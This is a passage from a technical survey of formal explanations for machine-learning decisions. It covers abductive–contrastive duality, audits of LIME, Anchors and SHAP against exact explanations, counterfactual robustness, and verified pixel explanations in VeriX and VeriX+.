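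2. Now suppose S is not an abductive explanation. Some counterexample then agrees with the original input on all of S. The features on which it differs contain a contrastive explanation, and S shares no feature with it.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together show that the abductive explanations are exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation. The minimal ones are therefore the minimal hitting sets.
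4. For the other half, changing only the features in a set Y can change the decision exactly when the features outside Y don't guarantee it, which means that no minimal abductive explanation lies entirely outside Y. So Y can change the decision exactly when it hits every minimal abductive explanation, and the smallest such sets under inclusion are the contrastive explanations.

The lender's applicant with a guarantor, an income and no debt has two contrastive explanations, {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}. The guarantor alone hits both, and a hitting set without it must contain both income and debt. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {guarantor} and {income, debt}, which are her two minimal abductive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both abductive explanations must contain the guarantor and at least one of the other two features, so the minimal hitting sets are the two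 contrastive explanations.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from a 1987 result by Raymond Reiter on diagnosing faulty devices. In Reiter's setting, a "conflict" is a set of components that can't all be working, given how the device behaves, and a "diagnosis" is a set of components whose failure would account for the behaviour. Marques-Silva applies this to explanations by treating each feature as a component and pretending to have observed a different decision. The minimal conflicts are then the abductive explanations, and the minimal diagnoses are the contrastive ones.

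The theorem covers only the question "Why not some other decision?" With three or more classes, a person may ask why she did not get a particular class. Ignatiev and colleagues show how to compute answers to this narrower question, but the duality doesn't extend to it.

### Listing every explanation

The deletion algorithm finds only one minimal explanation, but the duality makes it possible to find them all. Ignatiev and colleagues adapt an algorithm that keeps two lists, one for each kind of explanation, and repeats these steps:

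1. Find a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far that doesn't contain any abductive explanation already found. If there is none, stop.
2. Run the entailment check on this candidate. If it passes, the candidate is a new minimal abductive explanation.
3. If it fails, take the features on which the counterexample differs from the original input. Restore them to their actual values one at a time, and keep each restoration if a different decision is still possible. The features that remain free form a new contrastive explanation.

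A candidate that passes is always minimal, because any smaller part of it would miss a contrastive explanation on the list. A contrastive explanation found in step 3 is always new, because the candidate hits every old one and misses this one. Each round therefore adds one explanation. For the lender's applicant, the algorithm could run as follows:

| Round | Candidate | Entailment check | New explanation |
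|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty set | Fails | Contrastive: {guarantor, debt} |
| 2 | {guarantor} | Passes | Abductive: {guarantor} |
| 3 | {no debt} | Fails | Contrastive: {guarantor, income} |
| 4 | {income, no debt} | Passes | Abductive: {income, no debt} |

It then stops, because any other hitting set would contain one of the two abductive explanations.

Contrastive explanations are easier to find than abductive ones. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the number of solver calls needed to find one contrastive explanation can grow only logarithmically with the number of features. For one abductive explanation, every known method needs a number of calls that grows linearly in the worst case. They also know of no algorithm that lists abductive explanations without also computing contrastive ones.

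*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) points out that if the contrastive explanations have no features in common, the number of abductive explanations is exponential in the number of contrastive ones. For example, if the contrastive explanations are ten separate pairs of features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abductive explanations, because each minimal hitting set contains one feature from each pair.

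### The 2020 experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the explanations for 17,811 decisions from six datasets on income, loans, reoffending, credit risk and spam. The models were tree ensembles with 50 small trees per class, which an SMT solver can handle.

| Dataset | Abductive: mean number | Abductive: mean size | Contrastive: mean number | Contrastive: mean size | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) |
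|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 13.1 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Compas | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| German | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 16.9 | 193.0 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 23.1 |

The whole experiment took just under ten hours. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that complete enumeration is practical. That is fair for models of this size, although they had to reduce each Spambase email to ten influential words to keep the computation manageable. Enumeration matters for the German credit data, where a decision has about 59 minimal abductive explanations on average, so a person who receives only one sees a small and somewhat arbitrary share of them.

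On every dataset, contrastive explanations outnumbered abductive ones but were shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them for their shortness. Many contained a single feature, which by the duality belongs to every abductive explanation of the decision.

They also used contrastive explanations to find out what an image classifier had learnt. The classifier had to tell real handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network, and was right on about 80% of test images. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge was often enough to make the classifier call it a fake. The fakes had a few grey pixels along their edges, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learnt to rely on this flaw.

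SHAP, the feature-attribution method, had also marked those edge pixels as important, but without showing why. Over 100 images, the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations made up 40% of an equally long list of SHAP's top pixels, compared with about 8% for random choice. In a second experiment, with the digits 3 and 5, the overlap was 60%, compared with about 5% for random choice. The two methods still disagreed on many pixels.

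Later papers extend enumeration to other settings. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) enumerates bounded explanations of neural networks, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adapts the 2020 algorithm to explain the behavior of vision models in terms of concepts instead of pixels.

### The applicant and the auditor

The refused applicant with debts but no guarantor or income has two minimal abductive explanations, {no guarantor, no income} and {no guarantor, debts}. If the lender tells her only the first, she might find a job and apply again, but the lender would refuse her because the second still holds. To change the outcome, she has to change at least one feature in every abductive explanation. The contrastive explanations give the minimal ways to do that: finding a guarantor, or getting an income and clearing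 her debts.

For practical advice, she also needs values. A counterfactual tells her how much she must earn, but a contrastive explanation that contains "income" doesn't. She also needs advice she can follow, which rules out a counterfactual that changes her age. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals in the hope that one will be feasible.

The proof above suggests a more direct test, which is to fix all the features she can't change and run one entailment check. If the check passes, those features alone force the refusal, so nothing she does will help under the current model. If it fails, the counterexample changes only features she can influence, although the new values may be unrealistic.

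An auditor who wants to know what forced the refusal needs the abductive explanations. A counterfactual that adds a guarantor would show that the refusal depended on the lack of one, but not whether that lack was enough to force it. Wachter and colleagues give a similar warning about discrimination. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but race may still have mattered if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their law-school example, the counterfactuals changed the race of the Black students but not of the white students, although the same network scored them all.

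A complete list of explanations would tell the auditor more. By the duality, a feature appears in some minimal abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, so either list shows whether race is part of any minimal reason for the decision. But each list covers only one person's decision, so it can miss discrimination against others. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a guarantor or belongs to a favoured group. For an applicant outside the group who has a guarantor, the only minimal explanation is {guarantor}, yet the lender discriminates against everyone outside the group who lacks one.

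### Does a counterfactual stay valid?

People need time to act on a counterfactual, and they may not reach its values exactly. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies at the boundary between two decisions. In the small network, (0.9, 1) is a tie, but at (0.91, 1) the first output is 1.32 and the second is 1.31, so the decision is class 1 again. One remedy is to aim for a point beyond the boundary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another, which is to compute a region of counterfactuals that remain valid under small perturbations.

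The lender may also replace its model in the meantime. Kostrzewa and Zięba generated counterfactuals for one network and checked them on 200 altered versions of it. Some versions had slightly different weights. Others came from retraining with new data, different settings, another random starting point or another architecture. Counterfactuals from Wachter's method remained valid in 52% to 68% of cases, depending on the dataset. The table shows some results for HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit.

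| Method | Still valid after a model change (%) | Mean distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 52.1 | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7 | 0.363 |
| RNCE | 99.2 | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0 | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0 | 1.367 |

The most reliable methods require the applicant to make a change more than twice as large as Wachter's method does. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a counterfactual moves farther from the boundary when more of the plausible future models have to agree on it. APΔS seems to avoid the trade-off on HELOC, but it does much worse elsewhere. On a breast-cancer dataset, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after small changes to the weights, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random start.

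APΔS and RNCE both come with formal guarantees, but only for weight changes within stated limits. APΔS gives a probabilistic guarantee, while RNCE certifies a counterfactual against every such change. These guarantees cover the mildest kind of change, since Kostrzewa and Zięba found that small weight changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions, compared with 4.92% for retraining on resampled data. RNCE's counterfactuals also survived most retraining, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this, and the authors attribute it to how they retrained the networks. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) offers a different kind of probabilistic guarantee by requiring the prediction for the new input to be confident and have little variance.

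Abductive explanations also have this problem. Their guarantee holds for every input but only for one model, so an auditor has to repeat the entailment check after each model update.

A recommendation can stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines whether applicants who follow a recommendation still get the desired outcome after the model is refitted to data that include their actions. If many applicants acquire a feature that used to predict repayment but become no more likely to repay, a refitted model would give that feature less weight, and some of the applicants who followed the advice could be refused again.

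## Checking feature attributions and rules against exact explanations

Far more people use LIME, SHAP and Anchors than use formal explanations. All three only need to run the model on altered versions of an input, so they work on models of almost any type and size. For models that a solver can handle, exact methods can measure how often these three methods give wrong results.

### Three heuristic methods

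LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single input. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, it removes random words, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words still present. In the fit, an altered version at distance D from the original has weight exp(−D²/σ²), so the nearest versions count most, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood around the input. The linear model is limited to a few words, and their coefficients are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) requires the linear model to match the classifier only near the input, and warns that if the classifier is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear model.

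LIME can expose faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team. The worth of a set of features S is the model's average output over inputs that agree with the actual input x on S:

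v(S) = E[ f(z) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S ]

With n features in all, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. An equivalent procedure is to reveal the feature values one at a time in a random order, note how much the average output changes when feature i is revealed, and take the mean of that change over all orders. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the model's overall average. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scoring has this property and two further ones: an absent feature gets 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features, so the SHAP software usually estimates the scores, often on the assumption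 that the features are independent.

Anchors returns a rule instead of scores. In an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the rule is that any sentence with both "not" and "bad" gets a positive rating. A rule A is an anchor if

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

The paper sets τ to 0.95 and calls the probability on the left the rule's precision. For tabular data, the method fixes the features in the rule and draws the rest of the row from a validation dataset. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations.

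An anchor is therefore close to an abductive explanation, but it may fail on up to 5% of the inputs it covers, with common inputs weighted more heavily than rare ones.

### One solver call per explanation

An anchor specifies a set of features and their values, so a single entailment check can show whether the set guarantees the decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied this test to boosted trees, a type of tree ensemble. Each tree gives a score to one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. They encoded each tree for an SMT solver with one constraint per path. If the input meets all the conditions along a path, the constraint sets the tree's score to the value at the end of that path.

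Their small example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one test per tree. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile. The Anchors software explained this with a rule made of four facts: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule fails for the toad because it leaves out tails, the only feature the amphibian tree tests.

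The full audit covered 15,467 decisions on five datasets, which concern income (Adult), bad loans (Lending), reoffending (Recidivism and Compas) and credit risk (German). Each model had 50 trees of depth 3 per class. In the table, "wrong" means the features don't guarantee the decision, "redundant" means they guarantee it but at least one is unnecessary, and "correct" means they form a minimal explanation.

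| Dataset | LIME: wrong (%) | LIME: redundant (%) | LIME: correct (%) | Anchors: wrong (%) | Anchors: redundant (%) | Anchors: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3 | 7.9 | 30.8 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Lending | 24.0 | 0.4 | 75.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Recidivism | 94.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Compas | 71.9 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| German | 85.3 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

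Across all decisions, about 64% of the anchors and 61% of the LIME explanations were wrong. Lending was the exception, probably because its decisions are simple. Minimal explanations there averaged 1.4 features, so a short rule was often enough. On the German data, minimal explanations averaged 9.0 of the 21 features, and the shortest exact explanation the audit found had three. Anchors' rules for the same data averaged 2.2 features, so many were too short to guarantee the decision.

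The LIME figures need careful interpretation because LIME returns feature weights and does not guarantee a sufficient set. The user must also choose how many features it uses, so Ignatiev and colleagues set that number to the size of a minimal explanation they had already computed. They then tested whether the features LIME selected were sufficient. The results show that a reader shouldn't assume LIME's top features guarantee the prediction, but they don't show that the weights are wrong.

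The test is also stricter than the definition of an anchor. One exception anywhere in the feature space makes a rule wrong, even if the exception describes a person who could not exist. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, acknowledges this objection and reports that later audits, which excluded some impossible inputs, gave less negative results on average. The objection doesn't apply to every failed rule, since the toad was an ordinary entry in the dataset.

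Ignatiev and colleagues also corrected wrong explanations by running the deletion algorithm in a particular order. It tries dropping the features outside the heuristic explanation first, so it tends to keep the ones the heuristic chose. For the pit viper it returned no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Venom isn't on the list, although it is the only feature the reptile tree tests, because the six listed features make the reptile class win with or without it. When they are fixed, the reptile score is 0.0290 with venom and −0.0445 without it, and every other class scores −0.0537 or lower.

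On four of the datasets, the check took at most 0.17 seconds on average and the repair at most 0.41 seconds, similar to the running time of LIME and Anchors. On the German data, the repair took 8.26 seconds. For models of this size, a user could check a heuristic explanation before relying on it.

### How many exceptions?

The entailment check doesn't distinguish a rule with one exception from a rule that fails half the time. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how often anchors hold by using a model counter, which counts the solutions of a logical formula, whereas a SAT solver looks for only one. They encoded the classifier and each anchor as a formula, then counted the inputs that satisfy the anchor and how many of those get the decision it explains. The second count divided by the first is the anchor's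 precision when every input has equal weight.

The classifiers were binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, so they are easy to write in propositional logic. They had about 25 neurons per layer and were 82% accurate on Adult, 83% on Lending and 63% on Recidivism. For each dataset, the team computed anchors for 300 random inputs. The Anchors software reported an average precision of over 0.99. The table shows the mean gap between the reported precision and the precision found by counting, first over all inputs and then only over inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule.

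| Dataset | Mean gap, all inputs | Mean gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

A typical anchor for the Adult data held for roughly two-thirds of the inputs it covered. Exceptions to these rules are common, even close to the original input.

Exact counting was too slow, so these figures come from an approximate counter. Its formal guarantee is only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true one with a probability of at least 80%. If errors were often that large, gaps of this size would mean little, but earlier tests of the counter found an error of only about 4%.

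The gap doesn't prove that the software miscalculated. The software estimates precision on rows drawn from real data, while the counter gives equal weight to every combination of values, including a husband recorded as female. Some of the gap may come from this difference in distribution, and the experiment doesn't separate that from miscalculation. The anchor might satisfy a user who cares only about people like those in the data, but an auditor who looks for unusual cases or expects the population to change has more reason to worry.

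### Shapley values and irrelevant features

An entailment check tests whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision, so it can't be applied to SHAP scores, which only assign each feature a number. Critics have instead compared the scores with the full set of minimal explanations. They call a feature relevant to a decision if at least one minimal explanation contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) showed that an irrelevant feature can get a larger score than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Huang, 2023) adds that this problem affects exact Shapley values, whereas earlier complaints were about software that only approximates them.

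Two yes-or-no features are enough for an example. Let

f = x₁ ∨ ¬x₂

and take the input (1, 1), for which f = 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output. Fixing x₂ = 1 doesn't, because f(0, 1) = 0. The only minimal explanation is {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant. To compute the Shapley values, suppose that all four inputs are equally likely.

| Features revealed | Inputs that remain | Average output |
|---|---|---|
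| None | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 |

There are two orders in which to reveal the features, and each has weight ½:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1/2) = 3/8

φ₂ = ½(1/2 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = −1/8

The scores add up, as they should, to 1/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 3/4. But x₂ gets −1/8 although it is irrelevant.

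The same calculation works for the lender's applicant with a guarantor (G), an income (I) and no debt. The lender approves five of the eight possible applicants, so the average starts at 5/8. It rises to 3/4 if only the income is known, to 3/4 if only the absence of debt is known, and to 1 once the guarantor is known or the other two facts are known together. With three features, the weights are ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each set of one and ⅓ for the set of two:

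φ(G) = ⅓(1 − 5/8) + ⅙(1 − 3/4) + ⅙(1 − 3/4) + ⅓(1 − 1) = 5/24

φ(I) = ⅓(3/4 − 5/8) + ⅙(1 − 1) + ⅙(1 − 3/4) + ⅓(1 − 1) = 1/12

The absence of debt has the same role as the income, so it also gets 1/12. All three features are relevant to this decision and the ranking is reasonable, but the scores don't show that the guarantor is the only feature sufficient by itself.

Now suppose the applicant has debts. She still gets the loan because of her guarantor, and {guarantor} is now the only minimal explanation. The exact scores are 5/12 for the guarantor, 1/24 for the income and −1/12 for the debts, so income and debts have non-zero scores even though both are irrelevant.

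Marques-Silva describes a more extreme counterexample, a classifier with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 exactly when x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0 and the only minimal explanation is {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Those three features have scores of about −0.12 each, while the irrelevant x₄ has a score of 0.17, the largest in absolute value.

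A relevant feature can also receive a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues use a model with a numerical output that equals 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output. Revealing x₁ first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x₁ scores 0, while the irrelevant x₂ scores 1/4. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) generalises the example by setting the two outputs for x₁ = 0 to 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. The score of x₁ is still 0, and the score of the irrelevant x₂ is α, which can be any size.

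### What an average measures

The argument depends on Marques-Silva's explicit premise that a feature in no minimal explanation should get no importance. SHAP users need not accept it. Lundberg and Lee define the score as a change in the expected prediction when a feature becomes known, and none of their three properties involves sufficiency. By that definition, −1/8 is the correct score for x₂ in the first example. Learning that x₂ = 1 lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2 if x₁ is still unknown. The applicant's debts are a more natural example. They didn't matter to her decision, because she had a guarantor, but this lender does hold debts against people, and the score of −1/12 reflects that. A non-zero score for an irrelevant feature is therefore not an error in itself, because SHAP measures a feature's average influence rather than whether it is needed to guarantee the prediction.

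This reply is less convincing for the model in which x₁ forces the output and gets a score of 0. The average is still correct, but many readers will take a zero to mean that the feature contributed nothing. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that earlier work on Shapley values in explainable AI encouraged this reading. The counterexamples refute it and also show that the scores can't be relied on to rank features by how much a decision needed them.

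Scores based on averages also change with the distribution of inputs, even if the model and the person stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers a model g = x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x₂² is 13, and her score for x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and her score is +12. Increasing x₂ would lower her result in both cases. The sign of the score reflects how she compares with other people, but she could easily mistake it for advice.

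The counterexamples are small functions built for the purpose, so they prove that SHAP can mislead people but not how often it does in practice. On real data, the two kinds of explanation can agree considerably, as the overlap between SHAP's top pixels and the contrastive explanations of digit images showed.

### Scores based on sufficiency

The critics have since narrowed their target. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that using Shapley values to explain models would necessarily give misleading information. By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues attributed the flaws solely to the function v, the average output, and proposed to keep the Shapley formula with a different one:

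v(S) = 1 if S is an abductive explanation, and 0 otherwise

A feature's score is then the share of orders in which revealing it makes the revealed set sufficient for the first time. The idea comes from a measure of voting power that Shapley and Shubik introduced in 1954, in which a voter has power to the extent that her vote turns losing coalitions into winning ones. For the applicant with an income and no debt, the three features can be revealed in six orders. In four of them, the guarantor completes a sufficient set. In the other two, the guarantor comes last, and the feature revealed second has already completed one.

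| Applicant | Feature | Score from average output | Score from sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without debt | Guarantor | 5/24 | 2/3 |
| Without debt | Income | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Without debt | No debt | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| With debts | Guarantor | 5/12 | 1 |
| With debts | Income | 1/24 | 0 |
| With debts | Debts | −1/12 | 0 |

An irrelevant feature always gets 0 under the new definition, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. For f = x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ and the input (1, 1), x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. However, the scores are never negative, so they no longer show the direction of a feature's influence. The second applicant could not learn from her scores that this lender disapproves of debts.

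Computing the new scores exactly would take a very large number of entailment checks. Marques-Silva and colleagues expect this to be too slow for large models, so their program, nuSHAP, makes two approximations. It uses a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them, with a known bound on the error. It also uses a sample of inputs instead of a solver, and accepts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that agrees with the set gets the same prediction as the input being explained. This test is fast and works on any model, but it can miss counterexamples outside the sample. The scores are therefore accurate for the sample, to within the error bound, but are not guaranteed to be accurate for the model.

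The team compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, with models that included logistic regression, boosted trees and convolutional neural networks. Both programs used the same samples. The team compared the five highest-ranked features for each decision, with most of the weight on the first three, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings. They take this as practical evidence of SHAP's flaws, but that conclusion follows only if the sufficiency-based ranking is the right standard, which is the point in dispute. The experiment does show that the choice between the two definitions matters on ordinary datasets, not only on functions designed to make them differ.

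*Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests another repair, which scores a feature from the minimal explanations that contain it. The method was developed for database queries, where it measures how much each fact contributes to an answer. For classifiers, the paper proposes a "weighted sum" of abductive explanations. For example, each minimal explanation could have a weight of one divided by its size. The applicant without debt has the explanations {guarantor} and {income, no debt}, so the guarantor gets 1 and the other two features get 1/2 each. The guarantor is then twice as important as the income, whereas the score from sufficiency made it four times as important. Both methods start from the same two explanations, so using formal explanations doesn't by itself determine how important a feature is.

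The dispute remains open in 2026. Létoffé and colleagues now call the sufficiency-based values "corrected SHAP scores", a name that implies the original ones were wrong. But the correction relies on a guarantee over every possible input, and Bassan, Huang and colleagues report a common complaint that such a guarantee is too rigid and leads to large, uninformative explanations. One response is to require only that the fixed features preserve the decision with a probability of at least δ. This is essentially the definition of an anchor, except that the probability would be computed exactly.

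Adding a feature can invalidate a probabilistic explanation, though never an abductive one. With f = x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, the input (1, 1) and δ = 0.7, the empty set is a probabilistic explanation because the output is 1 for three-quarters of all inputs. The set {x₂} isn't, because its probability is only 1/2. The deletion algorithm relies on explanations staying valid when features are added, so for probabilistic explanations it can stop at a set that still contains a smaller explanation.

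## Image classifiers: from exact solvers to fast bounds

The 2019 method's explanations of handwritten digits kept about 64% of the pixels and had to hold however the other pixels changed. Most of those changes turn a digit into random dots that nobody would feed to the network. Later work on images therefore mostly uses bounded explanations, which only have to hold for images within a distance ε of the original.

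### Bounded explanations and adversarial examples

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define a set of features S as a bounded explanation when

∀x ∈ F : ( xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ) → κ(x) = c

For images, the distance ‖x − v‖ is usually the largest change in any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 0.05 lets each free pixel get lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full range.

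An adversarial example is an input within distance ε of the original that the network classifies differently. A bounded explanation is therefore a set of features that, when fixed, rules out every adversarial example. If the original input has no adversarial examples, the network is robust there, and the empty set is an explanation.

Because of this connection, the deletion algorithm can use any tool that searches for adversarial examples, provided the tool can hold chosen features fixed and reports an adversarial example exactly when one exists. If the tool runs out of time on a check, the algorithm keeps the feature, so the final set still guarantees the decision but may not be minimal. Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that the hitting-set duality holds for any fixed ε, so the methods for listing all explanations still apply.

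One of their examples has three real-valued features and a classifier that returns 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) gets class 1. Without a distance limit, the only explanation contains all three features, because a large enough change in any one of them changes the class. If distance is the sum of the changes and the limit is ε = 1, {x₁} is enough. With x₁ = 1, the class stays the same as long as x₂ + x₃ is at most 4, and within this distance x₂ + x₃ can't exceed 3.

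But if x₂ and x₃ both rise to 2.5, the class becomes 0 even though x₁ hasn't changed. That input is at distance 3, so a guarantee for ε = 1 doesn't cover it. Some researchers doubt the value of such local guarantees. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls current efforts to make models robust near individual inputs misguided, though it also lists developing bounded explanations, as an alternative to probabilistic ones, as future work.

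Huang and Marques-Silva tested their approach on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each had 300 neurons, whereas earlier exact methods could handle only a few tens of neurons. But these networks have only five inputs, so an explanation took five checks, while an MNIST image needs 784, one for each pixel.

### VeriX: choosing the order of the pixels

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the idea to images. The system runs the deletion algorithm and uses Marabou, an exact neural-network verifier, for the entailment checks. It saves the counterexample from each failed check, so every pixel in the explanation comes with an altered image that the network classifies differently. For a handwritten 1, these images show which pixels rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2.

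VeriX chooses the order of deletion by measuring how much each pixel affects the network's confidence in its prediction. For pixel i, the sensitivity is

sensitivity(i) = f_c(x) − f_c(x′)

where f_c is the confidence in the predicted class and x′ is the image with only pixel i altered. On traffic signs, VeriX sets the pixel to 0. On MNIST, where most of the background is already 0, it swaps dark for light. It then tests the least sensitive pixels first, so it can drop them while the influential ones are still fixed.

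The table shows average results for MNIST with ε = 5% and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with ε = 0.5%. "Bounds only" means that Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou with DeepPoly, a faster tool that computes bounds on the outputs and doesn't search further if they are inconclusive.

| Order of pixels | Verifier | MNIST: pixels kept | MNIST: time (s) | GTSRB: pixels kept | GTSRB: time (s) |
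|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sensitivity | Exact | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Random | Exact | 294.2 | 157.5 | 383.5 | 814.2 |
| By sensitivity | Bounds only | 330.8 | 106.1 | 385.2 | 858.4 |
| Random | Bounds only | 467.4 | 100.2 | 400.2 | 816.4 |

With the exact verifier and the sensitivity order, VeriX kept 23% of the pixels in a digit. The 2019 method kept 64%, but its guarantee was much stronger. With bounds only, the explanations of digits grew by 150 pixels, because VeriX has to keep a pixel whenever DeepPoly's bounds are too loose to prove it irrelevant. On the traffic signs, ε was ten times smaller and the bounds were nearly always tight enough, but they saved no time.

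The explanation depends heavily on the choice of ε. For one image of a 0, the network was robust at ε = 1%, so the explanation was empty. As ε rose towards 100%, more pixels had to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it is still free, so users can see the whole range and choose a value that suits their application.

They also compared VeriX with Anchors, whose explanations were larger, at 495 pixels on MNIST, but took only 13 seconds. To test the Anchors explanations, they kept the chosen pixels and overlaid the rest with other images from the same dataset. Only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 GTSRB explanations preserved the original class through all 1,000 overlays per image. The paper compares this with 100% for VeriX, but that score refers to changes of at most ε. VeriX gives no guarantee for overlays, which change many pixels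 by far more.

A similar problem affects the paper's most practical example, a network that helps an aircraft stay on the taxiway. The network takes a 27 × 54-pixel greyscale image from a camera on the wing and estimates the distance to the centreline. In one case it estimated 3.91 metres when the true distance was 3.94. The explanations followed the painted lines and sometimes included empty ground where a line could have been. Wu and colleagues conclude that modest changes, such as a weather-related difference in brightness, would not compromise taxiing. The guarantee doesn't support this, because it holds only if the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a change in the weather would alter those too.

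### VeriX+: testing pixels in batches

Most checks in VeriX confirm that one more unimportant pixel can be left out of the explanation. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which needs fewer checks because it can test many pixels in a single check.

The method resembles a binary search. It splits the ordered list of pixels in half and checks whether it can free the whole first half at once. If it can, that one check replaces hundreds. If not, it splits that half again and continues until it reaches single pixels, then moves on to the rest of the list. The order of the pixels doesn't change, so the explanation is the same as with one-by-one deletion. The method works best when most pixels are unnecessary. If every pixel has to stay, it takes more checks than one-by-one deletion.

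VeriX+ also changes the order in which it checks pixels. The old sensitivity measure sets a pixel to 0 or reverses it, although a bounded explanation only has to withstand changes of up to ε. The new measure lets one pixel vary by up to ε, holds the others fixed, and computes a lower bound on the output for the predicted class. VeriX+ checks the pixels with the highest lower bounds first, because changing them seems least likely to change the prediction. A smaller improvement speeds up each check, which compares the predicted class with every other class unless it finds a counterexample. VeriX+ starts with the highest-confidence rival, where a counterexample is most likely.

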